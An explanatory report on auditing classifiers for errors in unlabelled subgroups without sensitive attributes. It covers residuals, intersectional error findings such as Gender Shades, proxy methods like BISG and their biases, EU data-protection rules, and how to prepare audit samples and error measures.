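# Auditing a Classifier for Errors in Unnamed Subgroups Without Sensitive Attributes

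## Why a model can fail groups that nobody has labelled

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants who are likely or unlikely to repay, or photographs of benign or malignant moles. Developers usually report a classifier's average accuracy. A fairness audit examines how the errors are distributed across different people, usually by comparing error rates by race, gender or age. Many datasets don't record these attributes. Over the past decade, researchers have developed methods that search for badly served groups using only the information the data do contain.

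### Scores, labels and residuals

Suppose a lender's model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. The features, written x, are the recorded facts about the applicant, such as income and postcode. The model uses them to compute its estimate, a score f(x) between 0 and 1. The label y is 1 if the applicant repaid and 0 if not. The residual, f(x) − y, is positive when the model over-predicts and negative when it under-predicts. Some classifiers return only yes or no, so their scores are 1 or 0 and their residuals are −1, 0 or +1.

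| Applicant | Income | Postcode area | Years at address | Score f(x) | Repaid, y | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31,000 | North | 6 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |
| B | 24,000 | South | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 |
| C | 45,000 | North | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| D | 38,000 | East | 9 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |

These four residuals add up to zero, although the model was badly wrong about B and C. The residuals of whole groups can cancel in the same way. Suppose that among 1,000 applicants, 900 have an average residual of −0.01 and the other 100 have an average residual of +0.09. The overall average is zero, but the model overstates the repayment chances of those 100 people by an average of nine percentage points.

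A subgroup is any set of people that a rule or function of the features picks out, such as everyone who has lived at the same address for less than two years. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic that the auditor cares about but the data do not record; in the table, race is one. An intersectional subgroup, such as Black women, combines two or more attributes. The rows come from an audit sample, a set of labelled examples that the developers did not use for training, say 5,000 of last year's loans. The auditor needs fresh examples because a model can fit its training data closely and perform better on that data than on new people.

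### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which brought intersectional error rates to public attention, tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify a photographed face as "male" or "female". Existing test sets were of little use for comparing errors by both gender and skin type. In IJB-A, a benchmark that the US government had built to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the subjects had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Three annotators labelled gender and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type, using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. The researchers then grouped types I to III as lighter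 and IV to VI as darker.

The error rates below, in per cent, are the share of each group that the service misclassified.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
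| Lighter women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Darker women were 21.3% of the faces but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. With "female" coded as 1 and "male" as 0, IBM's average residual for darker women was about −0.35.

In the Face++ column, the error rates for darker and lighter faces were almost the same among men (0.7% and 0.8%) but very different among women (34.5% and 6.0%). Someone who compared only darker with lighter faces would have found error rates of 16.5% and 4.7% and concluded that the software handled dark skin badly, which was untrue for men.

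The overall error rate also depends on the mix of people in the test set. Weighting Microsoft's four group error rates by each group's share of IJB-A lowers the overall error rate from 6.3% to about 2.2%, although the error rate for darker-skinned women stays the same.

Image quality was one rival explanation, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, which had comparable resolution and the widest spread of skin types. On these, Microsoft's service made no mistakes on men or lighter women but misclassified 23.8% of darker women. The researchers cautioned that skin colour may go together with facial geometry or with styles of gender presentation that were rare in the training data, so identifying the group with more errors does not establish why they occur.

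Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the services in August 2018 and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error on darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error by 5.72 to 8.3 points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker women in the same retest. The results are good evidence that vendors could reduce these errors, but weak evidence that being named caused them to do so, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier. The gains were also measured on the same parliamentary portraits, which are easy to classify because the subjects are posed, well lit and facing the camera.

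This analysis required someone to look at 1,270 faces and record a skin type for each. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that without labels for skin characteristics, nobody can measure how accurate an automated skin cancer detector is for people of different skin types.

### When each attribute looks fair on its own

In Gender Shades, checking gender alone or skin type alone would have revealed a problem, but such checks can also miss one. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which race and gender are independent and evenly split in the population, and a classifier gives the good outcome only to Black men and white women. Half of each race and half of each gender get the good outcome, so checking either attribute alone finds no disparity.

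| Share receiving the good outcome | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a classifier gives the good outcome to every Black man and white woman and to no Black women or white men, and the four groups are the same size. The acceptance rate is then 50% for men, women, Black people and white people. If half of each of the four groups truly deserve the good outcome, the average residual (prediction minus true outcome) is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 for Black men and white women, and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for Black women and white men. Averaged over all men, all women, all Black people or all white people, it is zero. An auditor can detect the disparity only by looking at race and gender together, even though it is as large as possible. The example is artificial, but Kearns and colleagues report that standard learning methods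 produced similar violations on real datasets.

An American court faced a version of this problem four decades earlier. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, five Black women argued that the company's "last hired, first fired" rule continued the effects of its past refusal to hire Black women. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who built much of her critique of discrimination law on the case, recounts in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) that the district court in 1976 allowed a claim of race discrimination or of sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The court responded to the sex discrimination claim by observing that General Motors had been hiring women for years, but the women it had hired were white. It recommended combining the race discrimination complaint with another suit against the company, which the plaintiffs resisted because theirs was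 not purely a race claim.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit gives the figures in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the St. Louis plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973, which brought the total to 155 in a workforce of about 8,500. Black women were nearly 22% of the metropolitan area's population. When the recession came, the plant cut its workforce by about a quarter in January 1974, from 8,561 to 6,378, and laid off every Black woman except the janitor.

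The appeal judges did not fully accept the lower court's reasoning. They upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent part of the case back. Other courts went further. Crenshaw cites a 1980 appeal decision which held that the federal employment discrimination statute does protect Black women as a distinct group. Courts therefore never uniformly accepted the "one or the other" rule, but it clearly illustrates the limit of checking one attribute at a time. Such a check protects Black women only as far as their experience matches that of Black men or of white women.

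Examining combinations of attributes creates another problem, because the combined groups are small. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, another case that Crenshaw discusses, the court confined the plaintiff to statistics on Black women alone. It then observed that promoting two Black women to supervisor would have brought the numbers up to the expected level, and declined to find even a preliminary case of disparate impact. An audit has the same problem, because each added attribute divides the sample into smaller groups, where a real disparity is hard to tell from chance.

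Kearns and colleagues count 2^d protected groups for d protected attributes, so 10 attributes give 1,024 groups and 20 give more than a million. An auditor also can't require fairness for every possible set of people, because any imperfect classifier is "unfair" to the set of exactly those people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore choose a structured class of groups in advance and require fairness across that class. Multiaccuracy, the condition behind much of the method described here, similarly limits how strongly the residual may correlate with any test function in a chosen class. However, Kearns and colleagues assume the auditor can see the protected attributes and only needs to search their combinations, whereas the auditor in this report doesn't have those attributes.

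### Why the attribute is missing

Sensitive attributes are often missing because nobody asked for them. Photographs often come without demographic information about the people in them, and a business that sees no use for a customer's ethnicity has little reason to ask. The Dutch agency that pays student grants, for example, had no record of students' migration background when auditors examined its fraud checks. Where organisations do ask, some people decline to answer, and merged or inherited records have gaps.

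A dataset can also have an "ethnicity" column and still lack the attribute that the errors depend on, because its categories are too crude. Buolamwini and Gebru describe a US government evaluation of gender classifiers that used country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity, with ten locations, none in Africa or the Caribbean. Another study they cite found no effect of ethnicity using only two categories, Caucasian and non-Caucasian. Buolamwini and Gebru recorded skin type instead of race, partly because racial categories differ between countries and change over time.

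The law can also limit labelling. In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories cover data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. They do not include gender or age. The exceptions include explicit consent and, under Article 9(2)(g), a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

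Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act supplied such a basis for bias detection, but only for providers (roughly, developers) of the systems the Act classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that paragraph with a wider Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may still process special-category data, exceptionally and where strictly necessary, to find and correct bias. The permission now also covers organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, where the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to amount to unlawful discrimination. The article expressly creates no duty for this second group to look for bias.

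Six conditions apply to everyone:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively;
- there are technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security such as pseudonymisation;
- only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls;
- no other party receives the data or gains access to them;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
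- its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have served.

Two of these conditions bear directly on audits without sensitive attributes. If an organisation could have found the bias from ordinary features, the first condition seems to rule out using ethnicity data to look for it, so a search without that data is a natural first step. The bar on access by other parties also appears, on a plain reading, to prevent an outside auditor from seeing the data even when the company lawfully holds it. Article 4a also does not help when people never gave the information.

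The GDPR itself may change. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their position on a separate package of data and privacy amendments. White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council would take that position into three-way negotiations (trilogue).

### The auditor's starting position

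The auditor, who may be a regulator, a researcher or a team inside the company, therefore often begins with something like the lender's table above, but several thousand rows long. The auditor has only black-box access to the model. They can submit a case and read the score, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with the commercial services, but cannot inspect the code or the training data. The audit sample is labelled, so every row has a residual. It also contains ordinary features, such as income, postcode and years at an address, or the pixels of an image. It has no column for race, so the auditor cannot directly compute the average residual for Black women.

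The auditor can compute the average residual for any set of rows that the features pick out. A search over these sets might find that the model over-predicts by nine points for applicants in the South area with less than two years at their address. It cannot identify Black women as a group, because race and sex are not recorded, and it will detect harm to them only if a recorded feature or combination of features sets them apart from everyone else.

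## Deciding whether the available features can reveal the missing attribute

Before searching, an auditor should ask how much of the missing group's error the recorded features could reveal. That depends on how unevenly the group's members are spread across the features, and on whether members and non-members with identical records have the same outcomes.

### The visible and hidden parts of a group's error

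Let r be the residual, f(x) − y, and let A be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The auditor wants the group's average residual, E[rA] / P(A=1), where E is the population average and P is probability.

Now sort people into cells, so that everyone in a cell has the same recorded features x. By the definition of covariance, the average of rA within a cell equals the average residual times the share of members, plus the covariance of r and A. Averaging over all the cells gives

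E[rA] = E[ E[r|x] · P(A=1|x) ] + E[ Cov(r, A | x) ].

We call E[ E[r|x] · P(A=1|x) ] the visible part. It depends on the average residual in each cell, which an auditor can estimate from the audit sample. Correcting the average residual to zero in every cell removes the visible part, even if the auditor never learns which cells contain the subgroup's members.

The hidden part, E[ Cov(r, A | x) ], is non-zero when members and non-members with the same features have different residuals. If the model uses only x, it gives everyone in a cell the same score, so any such difference must come from the labels, and the hidden part equals −E[ Cov(y, A | x) ]. Membership then predicts the label beyond what the features predict, and no search over x can find this, however large the sample.

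If the model also uses information that the auditor lacks, such as browsing history, scores can differ within a cell too, and the hidden part also includes E[ Cov(f, A | x) ]. An auditor therefore has good reason to ask for every input the model uses.

### One group, three versions

Suppose the lender's data contain a single feature, z, which is 1 for the 25% of applicants who moved house recently. The group makes up 60% of recent movers and 10% of everyone else, so it makes up 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 22.5% of all applicants, and two thirds of its members are recent movers. The model gives every recent mover a score of 0.60. Among people who have not moved recently, the average residual is zero for both members and non-members.

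The three versions differ only in how often recent movers repay.

| | Shared error | Members only | Cancelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who repay | 48% | 40% | 40% |
| Others who repay | 48% | 60% | 90% |
| Members' mean residual | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Others' mean residual | 0.12 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Mean residual of all recent movers | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Mean residual of the whole group | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
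| Group's mean after correction | 0 | 0.053 | 0.133 |

When the error is shared, the auditor finds that the model over-predicts by 0.12 for recent movers. Subtracting 0.12 from their scores reduces the group's average residual from 0.080 to zero.

When the model is wrong only about members, the auditor finds the same 0.12 and makes the same correction. Members who moved recently still have a residual of 0.08, so the group's average residual is two thirds of that, about 0.053. The correction also makes the model under-predict by 0.12 for the other recent movers, whose scores were correct before. In the identity, the visible part is 0.25 × 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.018 and the hidden part is 0.012. Dividing each by the group's share of 0.225 gives 0.080 and 0.053.

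When the errors cancel, the average residual of recent movers is zero, so the auditor finds nothing. The group's average residual is still 0.133.

The auditor cannot tell "shared error" from "members only", because 48% of recent movers repay in both cases and the audit samples look the same. The auditor also cannot tell "cancelling errors" from a model that is correct for both groups.

Ordinary training tends to produce exact cancellation, because minimising squared error pushes the average residual in each cell towards zero. If the average reaches zero in every cell, the visible part of the error is zero for every possible group, and any remaining error is hidden. Audits of this kind therefore find the most error in models that fit their own features badly.

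The auditor can measure the hidden part with outside information, for example by asking some applicants whether they belong to the group. If the model's mean squared error is 0.18, residuals have a typical spread of about 0.42, so an average residual of 0.053 among 250 members would be about two standard errors from zero. Finding 250 members would require asking roughly 1,100 randomly chosen applicants, and the estimate assumes that those who answer resemble those who don't.

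### When the hidden part is small

Within a cell, Cov(y, A | x) equals p(1 − p) times a gap. Here p is the share of members, and the gap is the members' average label minus everyone else's. The hidden part can therefore be small because p is close to 0 or 1, or because the gap is close to zero.

The features may almost determine who is a member. Even a large gap in outcomes then contributes little, because the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.24 when members make up 60% of a cell to about 0.05 at 95% and about 0.01 at 99%.

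Alternatively, the features may almost determine the label, in which case there is little gap. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, give the example of tasks that people perform almost perfectly. Most judgements about what a photograph shows are like this. If the photograph determines the right answer, knowing the person's race adds no information about that answer, and the errors can in principle be detected from the image.

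Loan repayment, by contrast, depends on events and resources that an application does not record, such as a layoff or relatives who can help. If these differ between groups with the same recorded income and address, the audit will miss some of the error. Medical risk scores and predictions of reoffending have the same problem.

An audit may not be useful even if the hidden part is small. If a subgroup's members make up the same share of every cell, the visible part of their average residual equals the population average, and a search over features cannot pick them out.

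### How much ordinary features reveal

Removing a sensitive column, and even its most obvious substitutes, often leaves much of the same information in the remaining columns. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, tested this with self-organizing maps, which are grids of prototype records. Training repeatedly takes a real record, finds the most similar prototype, and moves that prototype and its neighbours on the grid towards the record, so neighbouring prototypes come to resemble each other. Training never uses the withheld attribute.

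The researchers first used answers to 22 questions on ethics and morals from the World Values Survey in five countries and withheld the respondents' ages. They placed each respondent on the grid and recorded the distance to the nearest prototype. The rank correlation between that distance and age (1 means the same order) ranged from 0.52 in the United States to 0.85 in Canada. Five other ways of compressing the data, including principal component analysis, gave correlations of at most 0.44.

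A second test used US census records from 1994 and 1995. Bingham and colleagues dropped every column whose correlation with the withheld attribute exceeded 0.3, along with columns that had no clear numerical order, which left 25 of the original 40. No remaining column had a correlation above 0.27 with age, yet the map's distance measure reached 0.83 for age. It reached 0.69 for income but only 0.43 for capital gains. Many columns that are each weakly correlated with an attribute can evidently be strongly informative together, so an auditor who checks columns one at a time will underestimate how much the data reveal about it.

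A single distance reached 0.85 without using age, which is surprising because a regression of age on the principal components did no better than 0.44. With only 22 questions, that regression could use nearly everything available to a linear model. The result is worth repeating on other data before an auditor relies on it. The study covered only attributes with a natural order and did not test race or gender.

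Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, trained a model to infer sex from chest X-rays, and it was wrong for 2.7% of patients. In census data without a sex column, their model was wrong for 7.9% of people. It relied on a column recording whether someone had given birth in the past year, presumably because the question does not apply to men. With images, how much information about sex the auditor can use also depends on how the images are represented numerically.

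### Predicting the attribute from names and addresses

If features carry so much information, the auditor could use them to predict the attribute and then compare the predicted groups. A prediction used this way is a proxy.

The standard American method for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two census tables. One gives the share of each racial group that has a particular surname, and the other gives the racial make-up of each area:

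P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | area).

For example, suppose that 0.20% of Black people and 0.05% of white people have a certain surname, and that an area is 30% Black and 70% white. The products are 0.30 × 0.0020 = 0.00060 and 0.70 × 0.0005 = 0.00035. Someone with that surname in that area is therefore Black with probability 0.00060 / 0.00095, about 63%.

The BISG formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname and place of residence are unrelated. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) note in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* that this ignores people's tendency to live near others like themselves. The census also undercounts minorities, and its surname list omits names shared by fewer than 100 people, which removes many minority surnames. BISG's probabilities are fairly accurate for the population as a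 whole, but less so among people of a particular income or social position.

These errors have legal consequences. US credit-card and car-loan companies cannot require applicants to state their race, yet must show that they do not discriminate by it. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) reports that the US consumer finance regulator used BISG in a case that ended in a $98 million fine against a car-loan lender. Critics objected that the method exaggerated disparities.

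Chen and colleagues showed how that can happen. Auditors commonly assign each person to their most probable group. For example, a lender might serve two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people from group a and 30 from group b, and the poor one has the reverse. If the lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, the true approval rates are 70% for group a and 30% for group b, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood "a" and everyone in the poor one "b" will report a gap of 100 points.

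Using the probabilities as weights avoids this mistake. Each resident of the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in group a and 0.3 in group b, and the estimated gap is the correct 40 points. Chen and colleagues proved that the weighted estimate for a group still has an error of −E[ Cov(A, Y | x) ] / P(A=1), where Y is the outcome under study. In an audit of errors, Y is the residual and this error is the hidden part with its sign reversed, so the weighted estimate recovers only the visible part. In the example of the recent movers, it gives 0.080 instead of 0.133 when the model is wrong only about members, and zero when the errors cancel.

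Predicting race from the features already in the audit therefore does not reveal differences hidden within a cell. A proxy helps if it uses new information, such as surnames left out of the original search, because it can then separate people who shared a cell.

Proxies are more reliable for measuring gaps in approvals than gaps in errors. If the model computes its decisions from x alone, everyone in a cell gets the same decision, so the decision cannot be related to membership within the cell, and a weighted estimate with the right probabilities is correct. Errors also depend on the true label, which may well be related to membership within the cell. An auditor could therefore use a proxy to measure the approval gap accurately and still misjudge the error gap.

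Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues suggest adding the outcome to the information used to predict race. In an audit of errors, this would mean predicting membership from the features and the label together. These determine the residual, so the hidden part disappears. Census tables do not record who repaid a loan, so the method also needs records that contain both race and the outcome, which it combines with census counts. The researchers report substantially better estimates on home-loan and voter data.

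### Proxies built where the attribute is known

Diana and colleagues consider an organisation that holds the sensitive attribute and wants to help developers who don't have it. The organisation trains a proxy on its own data and shares that instead of the attribute. The developers then use the proxy to train models with similar error rates across groups.

Such a proxy need not guess individuals correctly. It needs to give the right group error rate for any classifier that the developers might plausibly train. For a classifier h, the requirement is that

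E[ẑ · 1(h(x) ≠ y)] / E[ẑ] ≈ E[A · 1(h(x) ≠ y)] / E[A],

where ẑ is the proxy's value and 1(h(x) ≠ y) is 1 when the classifier is wrong. This is a form of multiaccuracy applied to the proxy, with the sets of people whom each classifier gets wrong as the groups. The training procedure works like a game. One algorithm searches for a classifier whose error rate the proxy misstates, another adjusts the proxy, and the two alternate until the remaining discrepancies are small.

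The ordinary probability P(A=1|x) meets the requirement exactly if membership and the label are unrelated among people with the same features. The same condition makes the hidden part zero. If it fails, the organisation can still tune the proxy, because its data contain the attribute and can also include the labels. An auditor who has only x and y cannot do this without data on the attribute.

In tests on New York census data, the researchers predicted six outcomes, such as employment and income, and treated race, sex and age in turn as the missing attribute. For income, classifiers trained with the race proxy had about one percentage point more error overall than those trained with recorded race, and the gap between groups was about 0.3 points larger. For age, the proxy worked almost as well as recorded age. For sex, the smallest gap the researchers could reach was about 0.7 points larger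 than with recorded sex. On some other tasks, the proxy failed and the classifiers broke the intended limits, although the researchers could detect each failure during training.

Only the organisation that holds the attribute can run that check. Diana and colleagues warn that a proxy may stop working unnoticed when the population or the task changes. They describe proxies as a second-best solution when collecting the attribute is impossible.

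### Limiting the worst case

Some auditors know only how often a proxy is wrong. Bharti and colleagues show that this is enough to set an upper limit on a group's error, with no assumption about how membership relates to the label. The auditor needs a labelled audit sample, a proxy ĝ that marks people as members or non-members, and the share of all people whom it marks wrongly, err. The limit is

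|E[rA]| ≤ |E[rĝ]| + min( err, √(MSE × err) ),

where MSE is the model's mean squared error.

The true and proxy quantities differ only because of people the proxy mislabels. No residual exceeds 1 in absolute value, so those people can contribute at most err to the difference. The square root comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and gives a tighter bound when the model is more accurate than the proxy.

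For a small group, the limit can be correct but too loose to be of much use. In the recent-movers example, marking every recent mover as a member is wrong for 17.5% of applicants. With cancelling errors and a mean squared error of 0.18, the limit on |E[rA]| is 0.175. Dividing by the group's share of 0.225 gives a limit of 0.78 on the group's average residual, whose true value is 0.133.

The measure err can also make a poor proxy for a rare group look accurate. If 3% of people belong to a group, a proxy that identifies nobody as a member has an error of only 3%. In the income data, Bharti and colleagues report a proxy error of 2.7% for Black women and 12.2% for white women, but the lower figure does not mean that the proxy identified Black women better.

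The experiments mostly concern multicalibration, which also requires scores to be right on average at each score level within each group. The researchers used the proxies to compute the worst violation possible in any true group, before and after adjusting the model. For decision trees, these worst-case limits fell as follows:

| Task | Attribute withheld | Limit before | Limit after |
|---|---|---|---|
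| Income above $50,000, California | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public health insurance, California | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fluid around the lungs, chest X-rays | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

These figures are upper limits on the possible violation rather than measurements of it, and they also weight a group's errors by its size. A group that makes up less than 13% of the population cannot have a violation above 0.13 under any model, so a limit of 0.13 alone gives no guarantee about the model's errors on that group.

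The improvement was also confined to decision trees. Other models, including logistic regression, were already well calibrated for the proxy groups, and adjusting them changed little. All the models were already multiaccurate for both the proxy groups and the true ones, so correcting average errors didn't help. The experiments show that the limit holds and that an adjustment can lower it, but they don't show a large hidden disparity being found and removed.

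### How inferred race can conceal discrimination

Social media platforms choose which users see an advertisement, and outside auditors have found that these choices can differ by race and gender. To test for this, an auditor runs two job advertisements at the same time for the same audience and compares who sees each one. Market conditions affect both advertisements equally, so a difference points to the platform's algorithm. The platform reports only totals, so the auditor must know the racial make-up of the audience in advance. Few US states publish voter lists that record race, and elsewhere auditors may have to infer it.

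In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters and assigned a race whenever its probability exceeded 50%. Of the people labelled Black, 50.3% were not Black. An audience meant to contain 15,000 Black and 15,000 white people would have contained about 9,600 Black and 19,500 white people.

They then simulated a platform that showed one of the two advertisements to Black users at 87% of the normal rate and to everyone else at 113%.

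| | Using true race | Using inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of viewers, skewed advertisement | 43% | 48% |
| Black share of viewers, neutral advertisement | 50% | 50% |
| Test statistic (significant above 1.64) | 4.07 | 1.39 |

The auditor would have easily detected the discrimination using true race, but the platform would have passed the audit if the auditor had used inferred race. Imana and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, wrong labels always shrink the measured difference, because each inferred group contains people whom the platform treats as members of the other group.

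They also propose a correction that uses the labels' error rates to estimate, from the platform's totals, how many Black and white people saw each advertisement. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, the uncorrected test missed the discrimination when the platform showed the advertisement to Black users at roughly 74% to 92% of the normal rate, and the corrected test found it. A larger audience or a stricter probability threshold also helped, though both cost more. This evidence comes from proofs and simulations, not audits of a live platform, and the correction requires error rates measured in the population under audit.

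In Chen and colleagues' lending example, wrong labels instead exaggerated the disparity. The imaginary lender decided by neighbourhood, which the auditor also used to infer race, so the inferred groups differed more than the real ones. The simulated platform acted on people's actual race, so mixing up the groups diluted the difference. Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber users in which inferred race sometimes overstated and sometimes understated disparities, but could still help identify which group was worse off.

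## Preparing the sample, the error measure and the features

Before the search, the auditor chooses which examples to include, what to count as an error and which features to use. A poor choice of any of these can hide a subgroup. The auditor should settle all three before seeing results, because it is easy to keep adjusting them until a pattern appears or disappears.

### The audit sample

The audit sample must contain no training data. If a model has memorised its training examples, searching them will reveal no errors, however badly the model treats a subgroup of new applicants. If the developer supplies the sample, the safest cases are those dated after training finished.

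The search can also overfit. Among thousands of possible subgroups, some will have large average residuals by chance, and a correction fitted to the same rows will seem to work because it removes the chance pattern along with any real one. The auditor therefore splits the sample into three parts. Of the lender's 5,000 loans, the auditor might use 2,500 for searching and 1,000 for fitting the correction, and set aside 1,500 until the final test.

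Researchers sometimes merge the first two parts. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, studied a method that repeatedly searches for a pattern in the errors and corrects it. In an experiment on predicting income, they trained the model on 27,145 people, used 3,017 others for both searching and correcting, and tested the corrected model on a further 15,060. In their theoretical analysis, they assume a fresh sample for each round, because the previous sample has already been used to fit a correction. When data are scarce, they suggest reusing a single batch and adding random noise to limit overfitting.

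All of a person's records should go in the same part of the data, because otherwise the final test would partly repeat the search on the same people. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used mammograms from patients who often had several examinations, and kept each patient's images together.

A subgroup with no members in the sample cannot affect any average, so no search will find it. A rare subgroup is nearly as hard to find, because its effect on a population average is its share of the sample times its average residual. If the model over-predicts by 0.30 for 1% of people, the effect is 0.003, which is below a tolerance of 0.01. If the auditor collects extra cases until the subgroup makes up 20% of the sample, the effect rises to 0.06. Kim and colleagues recommend over-representing subgroups in this way. They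 trained a gender classifier on more than 200,000 face images and audited it on the balanced parliamentary portraits from Gender Shades.

An auditor without the sensitive attribute can still over-sample a group by using a recorded feature, such as a neighbourhood where many of its members live. Averages for the whole population then need weights that correct for the over-sampling.

Lending data are also incomplete because the lender learns who repays only among the people it approved. If it rejected almost everyone in a subgroup, last year's loans include few of its members, and those few are probably unusual. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats this selection bias as a separate problem from errors in the labels. Adding more loans chosen in the same way will not fix it, so the auditor needs outcomes for people the lender would normally reject, for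 example from a small number of randomly approved applications.

### Choosing what counts as an error

The table compares five error measures on two people who did not repay (label 0). The model gave one a score of 0.60 and the other 0.99.

| Measure | Score 0.60 | Score 0.99 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed residual | +0.60 | +0.99 | For whom are scores too high or too low on average? |
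| 0/1 error | 1 | 1 | For whom is the yes/no prediction most often wrong? |
| Log-loss | 0.92 | 4.61 | For whom do the scores fit the outcomes worst? |
| Derivative of log-loss | +2.5 | +100 | Where would changing the score reduce the log-loss fastest? |
| False-positive rate | 1 | 1 | Which people with label 0 does the model most often mark as 1? |

Log-loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. Its derivative with respect to the score f is 1/(1 − f) when the label is 0 and −1/f when it is 1. Both equal the residual divided by f(1 − f), so the derivative is a signed residual with extra weight on confident predictions. Kim and colleagues used this derivative in their audit on face images because it lets their method converge in fewer rounds. They replaced values above 10 with a smoother approximation so that a few extreme cases would not dominate.

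The 0/1 error and the log-loss don't show whether scores are too high or too low, and both are high wherever the outcome is hard to predict, even if the scores are right. Suppose 50% of one group and 95% of another repay, and the model gives everyone exactly those probabilities. The average residual is zero in both groups, but the first has a 0/1 error of 50% and a log-loss of 0.69, compared with 5% and 0.20 in the second. A search on either measure would pick out the first group, although its scores are as good as the features allow. The higher error might be a reason to collect better information about the group, but it is not evidence that the scores are biased.

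Signed measures have the opposite weakness, because errors in different directions cancel. Suppose a yes/no classifier makes 30 false positives and 30 false negatives in a subgroup of 200 people, half of whom are truly positive. It predicts 100 positives, which matches the true number, so the average signed error is zero even though 60 people are misclassified.

| People | Number | False positives | False negatives | Mean residual |
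|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole subgroup | 200 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Predicted positive | 100 | 30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Predicted negative | 100 | 0 | 30 | −0.30 |

The classifier is wrong about 30% of the subgroup, but the average residual is zero because false positives and false negatives cancel. Among people with a positive prediction, each residual is either 0 or +1, so the errors can't cancel. If only 10% of all positive predictions are wrong, the subgroup's 30% stands out. Kim and colleagues therefore run separate searches on the whole sample, the cases with scores above 0.5, and the remaining cases. They add that false positives and false negatives may have quite different causes, each simple enough to find on its own.

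Splitting the sample helps less when the model reports probabilities. If it had scored the first 100 people 0.7 and the other 100 people 0.3, the average residual would be zero in both halves, because 70% of the first half and 30% of the second are truly positive. The decisions would still be wrong for 30% of the subgroup. An auditor who cares about decisions should apply the organisation's threshold and then search the residuals of the resulting yes/no predictions.

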